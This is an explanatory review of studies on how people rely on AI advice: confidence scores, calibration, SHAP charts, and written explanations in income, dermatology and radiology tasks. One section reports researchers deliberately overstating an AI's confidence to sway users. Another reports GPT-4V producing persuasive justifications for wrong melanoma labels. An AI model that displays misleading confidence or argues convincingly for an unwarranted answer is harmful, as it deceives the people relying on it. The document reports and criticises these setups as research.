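Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk guessed whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a table of eight of the person's attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute, the table showed how many people out of 10 with the same attribute earned above the threshold (for example, 5 for executives and managers). These figures gave lay participants some of the knowledge that the classifier had learned from the data.

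Each participant practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each case, they made a guess, saw some information from the model, and chose between their own answer and the model's. They then learned whether each answer was right. They earned 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. The groups differed in three ways:

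- **Confidence score:** half of the groups saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.
- **Prediction:** half saw the model's answer, and the others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it.
- **Extra knowledge:** half worked with a model that ignored marital status, and the display told them that they had this extra information.

Zhang and colleagues checked that the scores were well calibrated. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five ranges of confidence, so that uncertain predictions were as common as near-certain ones. This made the task harder than it would have been with a random sample. The model was right in 75% of these cases, compared with 84% of its ordinary test cases, and participants working without the model were right in 65%.

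The researchers measured trust by what participants did. The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer. For groups that did not see the prediction, it is the share of all cases they handed over to the model. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the final answer matched the model's. Someone who initially agrees with the model in 30 of 40 cases and switches in 4 of the other 10 has a switch percentage of 40% and an agreement percentage of 85%. Switching is the stricter measure because participants can agree with the model without relying on it.

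### Effects on trust

Participants who saw the confidence score switched more often, mainly when the score was above 0.8. Participants who did not see it switched about equally often at every level of confidence, so they apparently could not tell from the census record when the model was unsure. The score had the same effect on people who handed over cases without seeing the prediction. Extra knowledge made no significant difference to trust.

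In the second experiment, nine new participants saw the prediction with a bar chart of SHAP attributions but no score. The researchers compared them with the nine people who had seen only the prediction and the nine who had also seen the score. With the chart, the rate of switching was again about the same at every level of confidence. It was significantly lower than with the score and not significantly different from the rate with the prediction alone. Groups of nine are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the chart.

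In principle, a user could work out the model's confidence from the chart by adding up the bars. Suppose the bars show contributions to the logit for a high income, starting from a base of −0.8. For one person, marital status adds 1.5 and the other attributes subtract 0.6. The total is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.52. For another person, marital status also adds 1.5, but the other attributes add 1.8. The total is 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. Marital status is a prominent and sensible reason in both charts, although the first person's score is barely above 0.5.

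Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants checked whether the main reasons made sense instead of adding up the bars. That strategy works when a model has an obvious flaw, as in the LIME experiment where the model predicted "wolf" because of snow, but it does not help when a model's reasons are sensible and its confidence is low.

### Why accuracy did not improve

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the score, the chart or neither. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases difficult, so participants could not make a better prediction themselves when the score was low.

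An invented example shows how this works. A model judges 100 incomes, half with a calibrated score of 0.90 and half with 0.60, so it is right 45 + 30 = 75 times. A person judges the same incomes and is right 65 times. In this table, many of their errors overlap:

| Model's score | Both right | Only model right | Only person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (50 cases) | 35 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
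| 0.60 (50 cases) | 20 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If the person accepts every prediction, 75 answers are right. If they accept only the predictions with a score of 0.90 and keep their own answers when the score is 0.60, only 45 + 28 = 73 are right, even though this looks like well-calibrated trust.

Now suppose the person is still right 65 times but knows a lot about occupations that the model finds difficult. Their errors rarely overlap:

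| Model's score | Both right | Only model right | Only person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (50 cases) | 24 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.60 (50 cases) | 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 |

Accepting every prediction still gives 75 right answers, but following the score now gives 45 + 38 = 83. The person gains because they have information about the uncertain cases that the model lacks.

With only two possible answers, one side must be right in every disagreement. For any group of cases, the net gain from keeping one's own answers is therefore

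cases only the person gets right − cases only the model gets right

This equals the number of correct answers the person gave minus the number the model gave. For the cases with a score of 0.60, it is 8 − 10 = −2 in the first table and 18 − 10 = +8 in the second.

Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, although the gap was smaller when the model's confidence was low. On average, they would have done best to accept every prediction. To do better, they would have needed not only the confidence score but also some other sign of which of their own answers were right.

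Knowing a person's marital status did not give enough of an advantage. When the model was built without this attribute, its accuracy on test cases was 83%, only one percentage point lower than the full model's, so the other attributes must have made up for most of the missing information.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a more general limit on rules that combine a person's answer with a model's by using the confidence of each. Under their statistical assumptions, no such rule can beat the better of the person and the model once the errors of the two overlap too much. The limit does not cover discussions in which people come up with new answers. Guo, Wu and Yiu also cite an analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, and beat it in only 30% of cases.

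Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that in many of the other studies reporting that AI advice helps people, the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could have improved by always following it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment on detecting deception in which the model was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Explanations made participants accept both correct and incorrect predictions more often, and their accuracy rose because most of the predictions were correct.

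Developers can try to create complementary knowledge by training a model to be right where people tend to be wrong. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines such a model with one meant to build trust. On a benchmark built from records of people's accuracy and confidence, the combination raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard model, even though the two models were less accurate on their own.

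### When the person is unsure and the model is sure

A person's own confidence is one clue to which of their answers are right. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested its role with 112 participants and the same census data, raising the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Each participant judged 16 cases, four for each combination of high or low participant confidence and high or low model confidence. The researchers counted model confidence as high above 0.80 and low below 0.65. As in the earlier study, the model was right in 75% of cases.

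Participants answered alone, saw one of four displays and then answered again:

- the prediction only
- the prediction and its confidence score
- the prediction, the score and the model's recall for each class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model identifies correctly
- all of this, plus SHAP charts for the individual case and for the model as a whole

Only the group shown just the prediction and confidence score clearly exceeded both the model's accuracy and its own earlier accuracy. The groups that also saw recall or charts were more accurate than the model, but they had started more accurate than the others and did not improve significantly.

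The improvement came mainly from cases where the person was unsure and the model was sure. Accuracy rose significantly in these cases for every group except the one that saw recall without charts. When the person was sure and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed. When both were sure, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was significant only for people who saw the charts. Papantonis and Belle suggest that charts combined with high scores may have caused some overreliance.

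The charts did help people understand the model. Of those who had seen charts, 64.3% correctly identified which feature had mattered most for a particular person, compared with nobody in the other groups. Those who had seen charts were also better at predicting the model's answers and at choosing changes that would reverse a prediction. But they were no better at judging whether a prediction was correct, which users need to do to avoid overreliance.

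Seeing the recall figures changed people's behaviour, though possibly in the wrong direction. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a low income, 89% of those who saw recall switched to its answer, compared with 60% of those who saw only the confidence score. For high-income predictions, the rates were 41% and 57%. Papantonis and Belle attribute this to the model's 91% recall for low incomes and much lower recall for high ones. However, they treat recall as the share of a class's predictions that are right, which is precision.

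Suppose there are 100 people in each class, and recall is 91% for low incomes and 59% for high ones. The model then predicts a low income for 91 low-income people and 41 high-income people, so 69% of its low-income predictions are right. It predicts a high income for 59 high-income people and 9 low-income people, so 87% of its high-income predictions are right. A user who distrusted high-income predictions because of their low recall would distrust the more reliable predictions.

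Papantonis and Belle also criticise the use of switching and agreement to measure trust. In 29% of the trials where the participant and the model agreed, the participant rated their reliance on the model below 3 out of 7. Switching is better evidence of reliance, but people may switch only because they have no better idea, rather than because they trust the model.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, also used the income task and studied how well people judge their own answers. In a study with 94 participants, a calibrated score lowered overreliance but raised underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People whose own confidence was poorly calibrated tended to make more of both errors. In a later experiment, helping people calibrate their own confidence reduced underreliance, but not overreliance, and improved performance.

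### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

All three teams asked people to answer before seeing the model's information. Some earlier research had found that this order reduces overreliance by making people think for themselves, but *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite.

The 298 participants imagined working in a university support office. They read records of 15 second-year students, including grades and tuition debts, and decided whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave the right prediction for 11 of the 15 students. About half of the participants saw each prediction immediately, and the rest saw it after answering. In both groups, about half also saw the three features that best supported the prediction.

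People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction immediately. Their estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. The feature explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion.

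This result depends on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, and participants were paid the same however well they did. It is still a reason for caution about the income experiments, because a real loan officer will often see the model's answer immediately and may rely on it more or less than participants who had to answer first.

Spillner and colleagues also found little complementary knowledge. Participants who answered first were right 67% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the AI's.

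Reported trust correlated only weakly with agreement (0.25), so differences in one account for about 6% of the variation in the other. Reported trust was higher with explanations than without them among people who answered before seeing the prediction, but slightly lower with explanations among people who saw the prediction immediately. Findings about explanations from one procedure may therefore not apply to the other.

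### Whether calibrating a forecast changes decisions

Zhang and colleagues used scores that were already calibrated, so their experiment could not show whether calibration matters to users. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

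Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It had almost no effect on the correlation between the displayed probabilities and people's ratings, or on how much people said they trusted the model.

Calibration may still have changed people's decisions, because the correlation measures only how closely the ratings rise and fall with the forecasts. Suppose calibration lowers three forecasts from 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. A person might become less likely to cancel on all three days, yet the correlation could stay almost the same.

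Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat likely events as less likely than the stated probability and unlikely events as more likely. The perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71, at which a stated probability of 0.90 feels like 0.79 and 0.10 feels like 0.17. The correction adjusts the displayed number to offset this distortion. An exact reversal would show a calibrated 0.80 as 0.91, but the researchers' approximate formula shows it as 0.94, and shows 0.20 as 0.13.

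When the researchers applied this correction to calibrated probabilities, people's ratings followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments. This may be partly because the correction moves the numbers further apart, which makes differences between cases easier to notice. Reported trust again did not change, and the closer match doesn't show that people made better decisions. The correction also makes a calibrated forecast overconfident again, since it rains on only 80% of the days displayed as 0.94.

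### Deliberately overstated scores

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether overstating an AI's confidence makes the people it advises more accurate. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes from census data. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was in fact the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated and more accurate than a typical participant.

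People underused this advice. In an initial study, they changed their responses only about half the time. On the census questions, their accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.6%, although the advice was right about 78% of the time.

The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice. It predicts whether a person will react at all and, if so, how far they will move. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers, using a formula with two adjustable numbers:

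displayed score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Here A is the logit of the original advice, and α and β control how much the formula raises the score. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 0.54, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.80, and no score is below 0.63. The recommended answer never changes.

Overstated confidence makes people accept more of a model's predictions, both right and wrong. Suppose a person and a model disagree 100 times and the model is right in 70 of those cases. At a displayed score of 0.70, the person accepts 40% of the predictions and gets 46 answers right, 28 by accepting right predictions and 18 by rejecting wrong ones. At 0.80, they accept 60% and get 54 right, 42 by accepting and 12 by rejecting. The higher score leads them to accept 6 more wrong predictions but 14 more right ones. If the model were right in only 40 of the disagreements, the same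 increase in acceptance would lower their total from 52 to 48.

Vodrahalli and colleagues compared original and overstated scores with 50 new participants for each task. According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the overstated scores improved accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. Gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than for sarcasm and incomes, where it was right 78% of the time. When the researchers repeated the paintings and cities tasks with British participants, the average gain was 5.2 points.

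The obvious objection is that the method works by misinforming the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead people, and say they do not propose the method for practical use. Zou argues in Stanford HAI's article that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that even perfectly calibrated advice cannot prevent them if people ignore it. This does not answer the objection, because a person cannot properly weigh a risk that is displayed inaccurately.

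The confidence score also matters when a decision requires more than choosing the likelier answer. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan might lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 0.75. If the true chance is 0.70 but the display shows 0.80, the officer will approve a loan that the bank's rule would refuse.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that overstated confidence scores reduced the benefit of AI advice. In the experiment, 126 people identified cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated scores, 7.2 with overconfident ones and 6.5 with underconfident ones. Only 26% of the people who saw overconfident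 scores recognised that they were overconfident.

Their analysis separates the benefit of overconfidence from its harm. Compared with calibrated scores, overconfident scores added 2.9 points to the improvement in accuracy through greater acceptance of advice, but subtracted 6.2 through greater acceptance of wrong advice. Other effects subtracted another 1.3, for a net loss of about 4.7 points. Vodrahalli and colleagues had their largest gains with advice that was wrong only about 10% of the time, so there was far less wrong advice that overstated scores could make persuasive.

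In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants that the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About 74% of participants then recognised the overconfidence. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and overall they did no better than people without this help. A developer who secretly overstated confidence scores could expect a similar loss of trust if users found out.

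Taking the user's own confidence into account may make scores more useful without overstating them. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez, 2023) studies how a model's confidence should relate to the user's. Suppose predictions with a score of 0.80 are right 90% of the time when the user feels sure and 70% when the user feels unsure. If the two situations are equally common, the score is calibrated overall but wrong in each. Developers could calibrate it separately for each situation and display 0.90 or 0.70. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this kind of adjustment with 703 people playing an online card game, and it improved their decisions.

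## Four explanation displays for skin diagnosis

In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, a chart of feature contributions had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Written explanations had a clearer effect on lay people judging photographs of moles. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays and found that written reasons raised lay accuracy most when the classifier was right and lowered it most when it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the paper's final version in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from the lead author's department, gives the same main figures, rounded.

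### Ten right predictions and two wrong ones

The 623 lay participants decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first studied the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and evolution (change over time). Each person then judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82. The pool had equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, and equal numbers of photographs of light and dark skin.

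Xu and colleagues trained an image network to classify the moles and assigned each participant at random to one of four displays:

- the predicted class and the network's confidence score, with no further explanation
- a heat map from Grad-CAM, a common method for image networks
- three similar photographs with the same label as the prediction
- a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can process images

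Every participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3%, which was close to the network's real performance. Participants judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's output and once without it, and rated their confidence each time. Some answered alone first, and the others saw the AI's output first.

Every participant saw both correct and incorrect predictions, so the researchers could measure each display's effect when the AI was wrong. This is not possible in many studies of explanations. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations helped, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

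### The average gain and the loss on errors

Lay accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

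The last column hides the losses because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by five to one. For text, the average is

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

A developer who measured only average accuracy would choose the text display and never learn that it did the most damage on errors.

How accurate must the AI be for text to beat the confidence-only display? If p is the share of predictions that are right, text gives the higher average when

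p × 13.4 − (1 − p) × 21.1 > p × 8.6 − (1 − p) × 14.6

This simplifies to p × 4.8 > (1 − p) × 6.5, so p must exceed 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. But with an AI that is right only 58% of the time, either display would make people less accurate than they would be with no AI. Text improves their accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, and the confidence-only display only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. The next table applies the same calculation to three invented levels of AI accuracy.

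| AI accuracy | Change with confidence only | Change with text |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

On these figures, text gives the higher average accuracy whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing. An argument against text therefore has to be that the errors it adds are especially harmful. In 1,200 judgements, with the AI right in 1,000 and wrong in 200, text produces 48 more correct answers than the confidence-only display where the AI is right and 13 fewer where it is wrong. The confidence-only display would be better if each of those 13 extra errors did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each of the 48 extra correct answers did good.

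A ratio like that is plausible for skin cancer, because a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm often means an unnecessary appointment. Xu and colleagues do not divide each display's losses into missed melanomas and false alarms, so the balance is not yet known. They report that AI assistance as a whole raised accuracy by 11.1 points on nevi and by 0.5 points on melanomas, and that the melanoma gain was not significant. Most of the benefit was therefore fewer false alarms.

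The 58% threshold is a rough estimate. It assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might notice more of its errors and become suspicious. It also depends on two differences that could each be due to chance: the advantage of text over the confidence-only display when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and its disadvantage when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11). However, the gap between a display's effect on right predictions and its effect on wrong ones was significantly wider with text, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03). This is reasonable evidence that text made lay people follow the AI more closely, but much weaker evidence about exactly how accurate the AI must be for text to be worthwhile.

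People who saw only the prediction and its confidence score also lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues report the network's accuracy but not its calibration, so it is unclear whether participants ignored a useful warning from the score or never received one.

### How text justified a wrong melanoma label

In this experiment, the image network chose the diagnosis and GPT-4V explained it. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the network's label, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person in short bullet points that followed the ABCDE rule. They told it to skip criteria without visual evidence and to list only those it was certain of. They did not ask whether the label was right or whether anything in the picture counted against it.

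GPT-4V also received neither the network's confidence score nor any information about how the network had reached its prediction. It got the same instruction for a melanoma label whether the score was 0.55 or 0.99, so the text could not reflect the network's uncertainty. The bullet points gave reasons someone might apply the label to that photograph, which may have had little to do with the features the network used.

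In one case, the photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an unusual appearance, and the network labelled it melanoma. The text described signs of melanoma in the mole's symmetry, colour and border, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could look at the picture and see that the statement was roughly true, but they needed to know that some benign moles are asymmetric too.

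Xu and colleagues report that the criteria cited in the text were rarely invented outright. More often, they were only partly present or hard to see. Checking facts is therefore unlikely to be an easy fix, because each bullet point can be defensible while the conclusion is wrong. The researchers suggest that text persuades because it gives a complete story, whereas a heat map still needs interpretation, and that the words "irregular border" can change how a reader sees an ambiguous border. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiment did not test them.

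Some evidence suggests that participants did not judge the text by its quality. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, with only moderate agreement. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text improved accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and by more than 11 points more than heat maps. Trusting the text helped in these cases because the label was right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

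When the AI was wrong, people's confidence also tracked their accuracy significantly less well with text than with the other displays, and Zewe reports that they were more confident in their wrong answers. Someone who is certain that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor, even though they might have gone if they had accepted the wrong label with some doubt.

Some of these findings may be specific to the set-up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction to the model may have encouraged a confident tone, and that newer models could behave differently. With a different instruction, such as one asking for evidence on both sides, the same model might have written a less persuasive text.

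### Primary care physicians

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They could not examine the patient or read a medical history. The AI was right in 9.5 of the 12 cases on average.

The physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time when working alone. AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points, and the displays ranked in nearly the opposite order from the lay experiment. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence score alone, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. The 8.1-point difference between the first and last of these could easily be due to chance, so the results do not establish that physicians did worse with text than with the prediction and confidence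 score alone.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the errors, and Columbia DBMI describes their expertise as a "firewall". But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had very little room to fall. If they were about as accurate on these cases as on the rest, a wrong prediction could spoil a correct answer in only about one case in nine. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A physician's score would also stay the same if they replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

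The comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. This supports the idea that experience helps, although the definition also includes people who ignored the AI and did not know the answer.

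Text had opposite effects on the confidence of physicians and lay people. Among physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. When the AI was wrong, the correlation held up better with text than with the other explanations. The researchers suspect that physicians treated the text with caution and so thought harder. A higher correlation does not mean that the physicians' confidence was calibrated, because physicians who felt 70% sure on average but were right 30% of the time could produce the same correlation if the surer ones were right more often.

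The physicians seem to have resisted partly because they answered first. When they saw the AI's output before making a diagnosis, the share of deferential physicians rose, with the largest increase, 19 points, for text. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points and not significant. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either group, and Spillner and colleagues found that people who answered first accepted more wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call it clear evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first.

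### The white box paradox

A persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong, so explanations may have no benefit or do harm. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, call this possibility the "white box paradox", a term from earlier work. Researchers often call an unexplained model a black box, and much of the case for explaining it is that explanations let users catch its mistakes. The lay participants' results with text explanations fit the paradox well.

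Bergomi and colleagues' own experiment is a less certain example. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia read COVID-19 patients' records alongside predictions of whether each patient had needed a hospital bed or could recover at home. Each clinician saw five right predictions followed by five wrong ones, all with three kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted every right one, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

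That is a high rate of agreement with errors, but every clinician saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused it. The clinicians also did not record their own judgement before seeing the AI's prediction, and the wrong predictions seem to have involved more borderline patients. Five correct predictions in a row may have built up trust before the first error. The more experienced clinicians tended to agree with the AI more often, which does not fit the idea that expertise protects against AI errors, though ten people are too few to establish a trend.

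A 2023 experiment in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues does include the missing comparison, between biased predictions with and without explanations. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions, or vignettes, with help from biased models. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps, a difference that could be due to chance. The harm therefore came mostly from the predictions themselves, and the heat maps neither noticeably added to it nor prevented it.

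Later studies of heat maps have mostly had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the displays grew more detailed.

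The review also discusses an experiment with 92 radiologists, which was outside its main set because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. When a hospital put heat maps into an emergency department's normal work, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses at all. They therefore gained nothing from the system's correct predictions, which is disappointing if the system is often right.

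Clinicians nevertheless tend to like explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

One of the two studies that Ud Din and colleagues list as finding harm, the experiment in Pavia, does not clearly show it. They describe its 86% as agreement with deliberately misclassified cases, but the figure covers right and wrong predictions together, and the study had no group without explanations. That leaves one study with clear evidence of harm, which is too little to say how common the white box paradox is among clinicians. The wider literature is also weak, because the median study involved ten clinicians and the reviewers judged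 about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

### Explanations that helped specialists

Dermatologists have done better with explanations than the lay participants did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested a system that explained its predictions using the kinds of features dermatologists use. The explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses compared with plain predictions, but neither result shows that they made better decisions.

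A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, measured the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, which gives equal weight to melanomas and nevi. It was 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The improvement was significant but uneven. On the cases they saw, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 22 stayed the same and 20, more than a quarter, did worse.

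The most encouraging result for written explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4 in different formats:

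- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the five likeliest conditions, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working alone.

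Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage to radiologists spotting errors better when they can follow the reasoning, but their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. The table shows how often the radiologists' answer matched GPT-4's or, for the list, the first condition listed. Some results are ranges because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

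| Format | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step reasoning as with no explanation, whereas the text in the lay experiment misled people more. The reasoning's benefit over the plain diagnosis seems to have come from radiologists accepting more correct diagnoses. Only the list of five conditions looks like a case of the white box paradox. The researchers suggest that such a list feels complete and discourages people from thinking of other conditions.

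The format also changed GPT-4's answers, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the plain diagnosis and 13 with the list, so each group of radiologists saw a different set of errors. The 30% figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases, and the errors in the list may have been more plausible. The one extra case that GPT-4 got right with step-by-step reasoning could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points by which that format beat the plain diagnosis.

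Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with different results. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. Restricting the analysis in this way removes many of the cases in which AI advice mattered most, so it may hide a real effect. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of written reasoning need not increase overreliance among specialists, and weaker evidence that it makes them better at judging the AI.

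Expertise probably affects how readers respond to text explanations, since a radiologist can compare each step with years of training, while a lay person with a few minutes' instruction has little to compare it with. But the texts also differed. GPT-4 produced its reasoning while reaching its own diagnosis, whereas GPT-4V had to justify a label that another model had chosen. Nobody has shown both kinds of text to both kinds of reader, so we can't conclude that text is dangerous for lay people and safe for experts.

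### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples are more promising than heat maps. Their strongest study compared LIME and another heat-map method with counterfactual images, which are pictures altered so that the model would put them in another class. The 118 participants preferred the counterfactual images on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. But they were not medical experts, and higher trust and satisfaction do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

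Two smaller studies are closer to what users need, and only these two found that explanations reduced acceptance of wrong predictions. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of heat maps, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians used a "judicial" display that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy and trust calibration were better than with a single prediction.

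The lay experiment shows that examples alone are not enough. Similar images led to slightly larger losses on wrong predictions than heat maps did (17.0 points against 15.3). All three images had the same label as the prediction, so if the network mistook a nevus for a melanoma, the participant saw three melanomas that resembled it and no nevi, even if the training data contained nevi that looked just as similar.

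A display could instead show the closest melanomas beside the closest nevi, or present a language model's best case both for and against the predicted label. For the dysplastic nevus, the case against the label might have included the fact that benign moles can have uneven shapes and colours. But a fluent argument against a correct melanoma label could persuade someone to ignore a cancer. Ten clinicians are far too few to measure that risk, and the group included no lay people.

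## A separate reliability score beside the prediction

A program can show users the training photographs that most resemble a new one as examples, and it can also compute a reliability score from them. *SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for skin photographs that shows this score beside the prediction. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how 418 people rated predictions displayed this way.

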